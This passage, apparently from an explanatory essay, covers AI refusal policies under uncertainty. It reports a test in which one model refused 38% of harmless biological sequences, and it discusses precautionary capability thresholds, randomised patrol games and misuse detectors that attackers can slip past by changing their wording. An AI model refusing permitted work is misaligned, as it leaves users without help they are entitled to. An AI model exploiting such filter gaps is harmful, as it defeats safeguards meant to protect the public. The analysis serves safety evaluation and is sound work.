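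Outsiders can measure some of these drawbacks. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error, so Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences with little or no clear gain in screening out toxins. The third model, Haiku 4.5, refused almost nothing in either group. Models from the same company can evidently follow very different refusal policies in practice.

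### Acting without definite evidence

Companies also have to decide whether a model is capable enough to need their strictest safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 hadn't definitely passed the threshold, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

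OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, a report on the product's risks and safeguards, classified the agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for that classification. But it had some evidence. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the agent got four out of ten questions right on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model. The classification led to new safeguards, which Fortune (2025) reported included refusing prompts that could be intended to help someone make a bioweapon.

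Both decisions resemble acting on an upper probability, because the company acts when the danger is possible rather than waiting until it is likely. But under the threshold rule, a single prior can justify the same decisions if the possible harm is large enough.

As with the five adapters, the two approaches differ only when the average estimate is too low to act on but the highest one isn't. The companies explained their decisions in words rather than probabilities, so we can't tell which approach they used.

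The resemblance also has limits. A strict worst-case rule might have kept the models off the market, but both companies released theirs with safeguards. Their uncertainty was about what a model can do, which, unlike attackers' wording, doesn't change in response to the company's decision.

By 2026 the two companies' rules had changed in different ways. Anthropic's newer policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to following those recommendations, so what it does may depend partly on its competitors. It still uses precautionary reasoning in particular cases. For example, Anthropic said it gave Fable 5 a broad biology filter partly because it was no longer certain a narrow one would be enough.

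OpenAI still acts on possibilities, but in more stages. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release after an assessment that the model *might* reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It planned to release the model anyway, based on its overall judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the remaining risk of severe harm.

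### Patrols that attackers can watch

Security agencies have planned against adaptive opponents for longer than AI companies have. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes how the program models the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target.

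Suppose there are two terminals and one patrol, and the defender would lose 2 from a successful attack on the first terminal and 1 from a successful attack on the second. If the patrol always guards the first, attackers go to the second and the loss is 1. If it guards the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, the expected loss is 2/3 at either terminal, which is the lowest worst-case loss any schedule can achieve.

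The defender can do better with some knowledge of what attackers want. Suppose attackers value the second terminal v times as much as the first. A defender who is sure that v = 1 can guard each terminal about half the time, expecting this to be just enough to steer attackers to the second, for a loss of about 0.5. But if v is really 0.8, they attack the first terminal and the loss is about 1.

A defender who knows only that v is between 0.8 and 1.25 should guard the first terminal about 56% of the time. Attackers then prefer the second for any v in that range, and the loss is about 0.56. Compared with the schedule based on the single estimate, this loss is about 0.06 higher if the estimate is right and about 0.44 lower if v is 0.8. This schedule also does better than the one that assumes nothing about v, because the interval rules out some attackers without requiring the defender to know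 exactly what the rest want.

The field evidence doesn't test this advantage separately. Airport police used ARMOR for about ten years and saw a significant increase in seizures of guns and drugs after introducing it. But seizures can rise because patrols improve or because more people carry contraband, and attacks on airports are too rare to serve as a measure.

Related programs have scheduled US air marshals since 2009 and Coast Guard patrols in several ports. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) says that only one of these systems, TRUSTS, which planned patrols on the Los Angeles Metro, had been properly evaluated in the field. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports that a field deployment on the Metro improved fare-evasion outcomes compared with static methods. That deployment used a Bayesian version of the game, which assigns probabilities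 to different kinds of opponent instead of using intervals.

Even the Metro result doesn't transfer easily to refusals. Patrols have to be random because there aren't enough officers to be everywhere, but a filter can check every request. A refused user can also usually try again without penalty, unlike a rider caught without a ticket.

### Attacks that nobody records

A filter's operator doesn't see the attacks that succeed without triggering it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. Since June 2026, this method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Any estimate of the share of harmful requests would have been too low if it relied only on those other methods.

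The new method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%, but this comparison leaves out attacks that fool both systems. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, more than 99% of the flags reviewers see will be false alarms, even if the method catches 78% of all harmful conversations.

Operators also rarely have a control group. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter scores real traffic without acting on the scores. This estimates false refusals well, but attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that doesn't block them. Once an operator turns the filter on, attackers may change their wording, and the operator can't observe what they would have done without it. Comparing the months before and after launch doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because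 the model and its users change too.

Companies also choose what to release. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, partly because the full version could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions keep outsiders from checking all of the evidence. Outsiders can send their own test requests and count the refusals, as *BioFirewall* did, but those counts don't show how many real requests come from attackers or how much harm the answers do.
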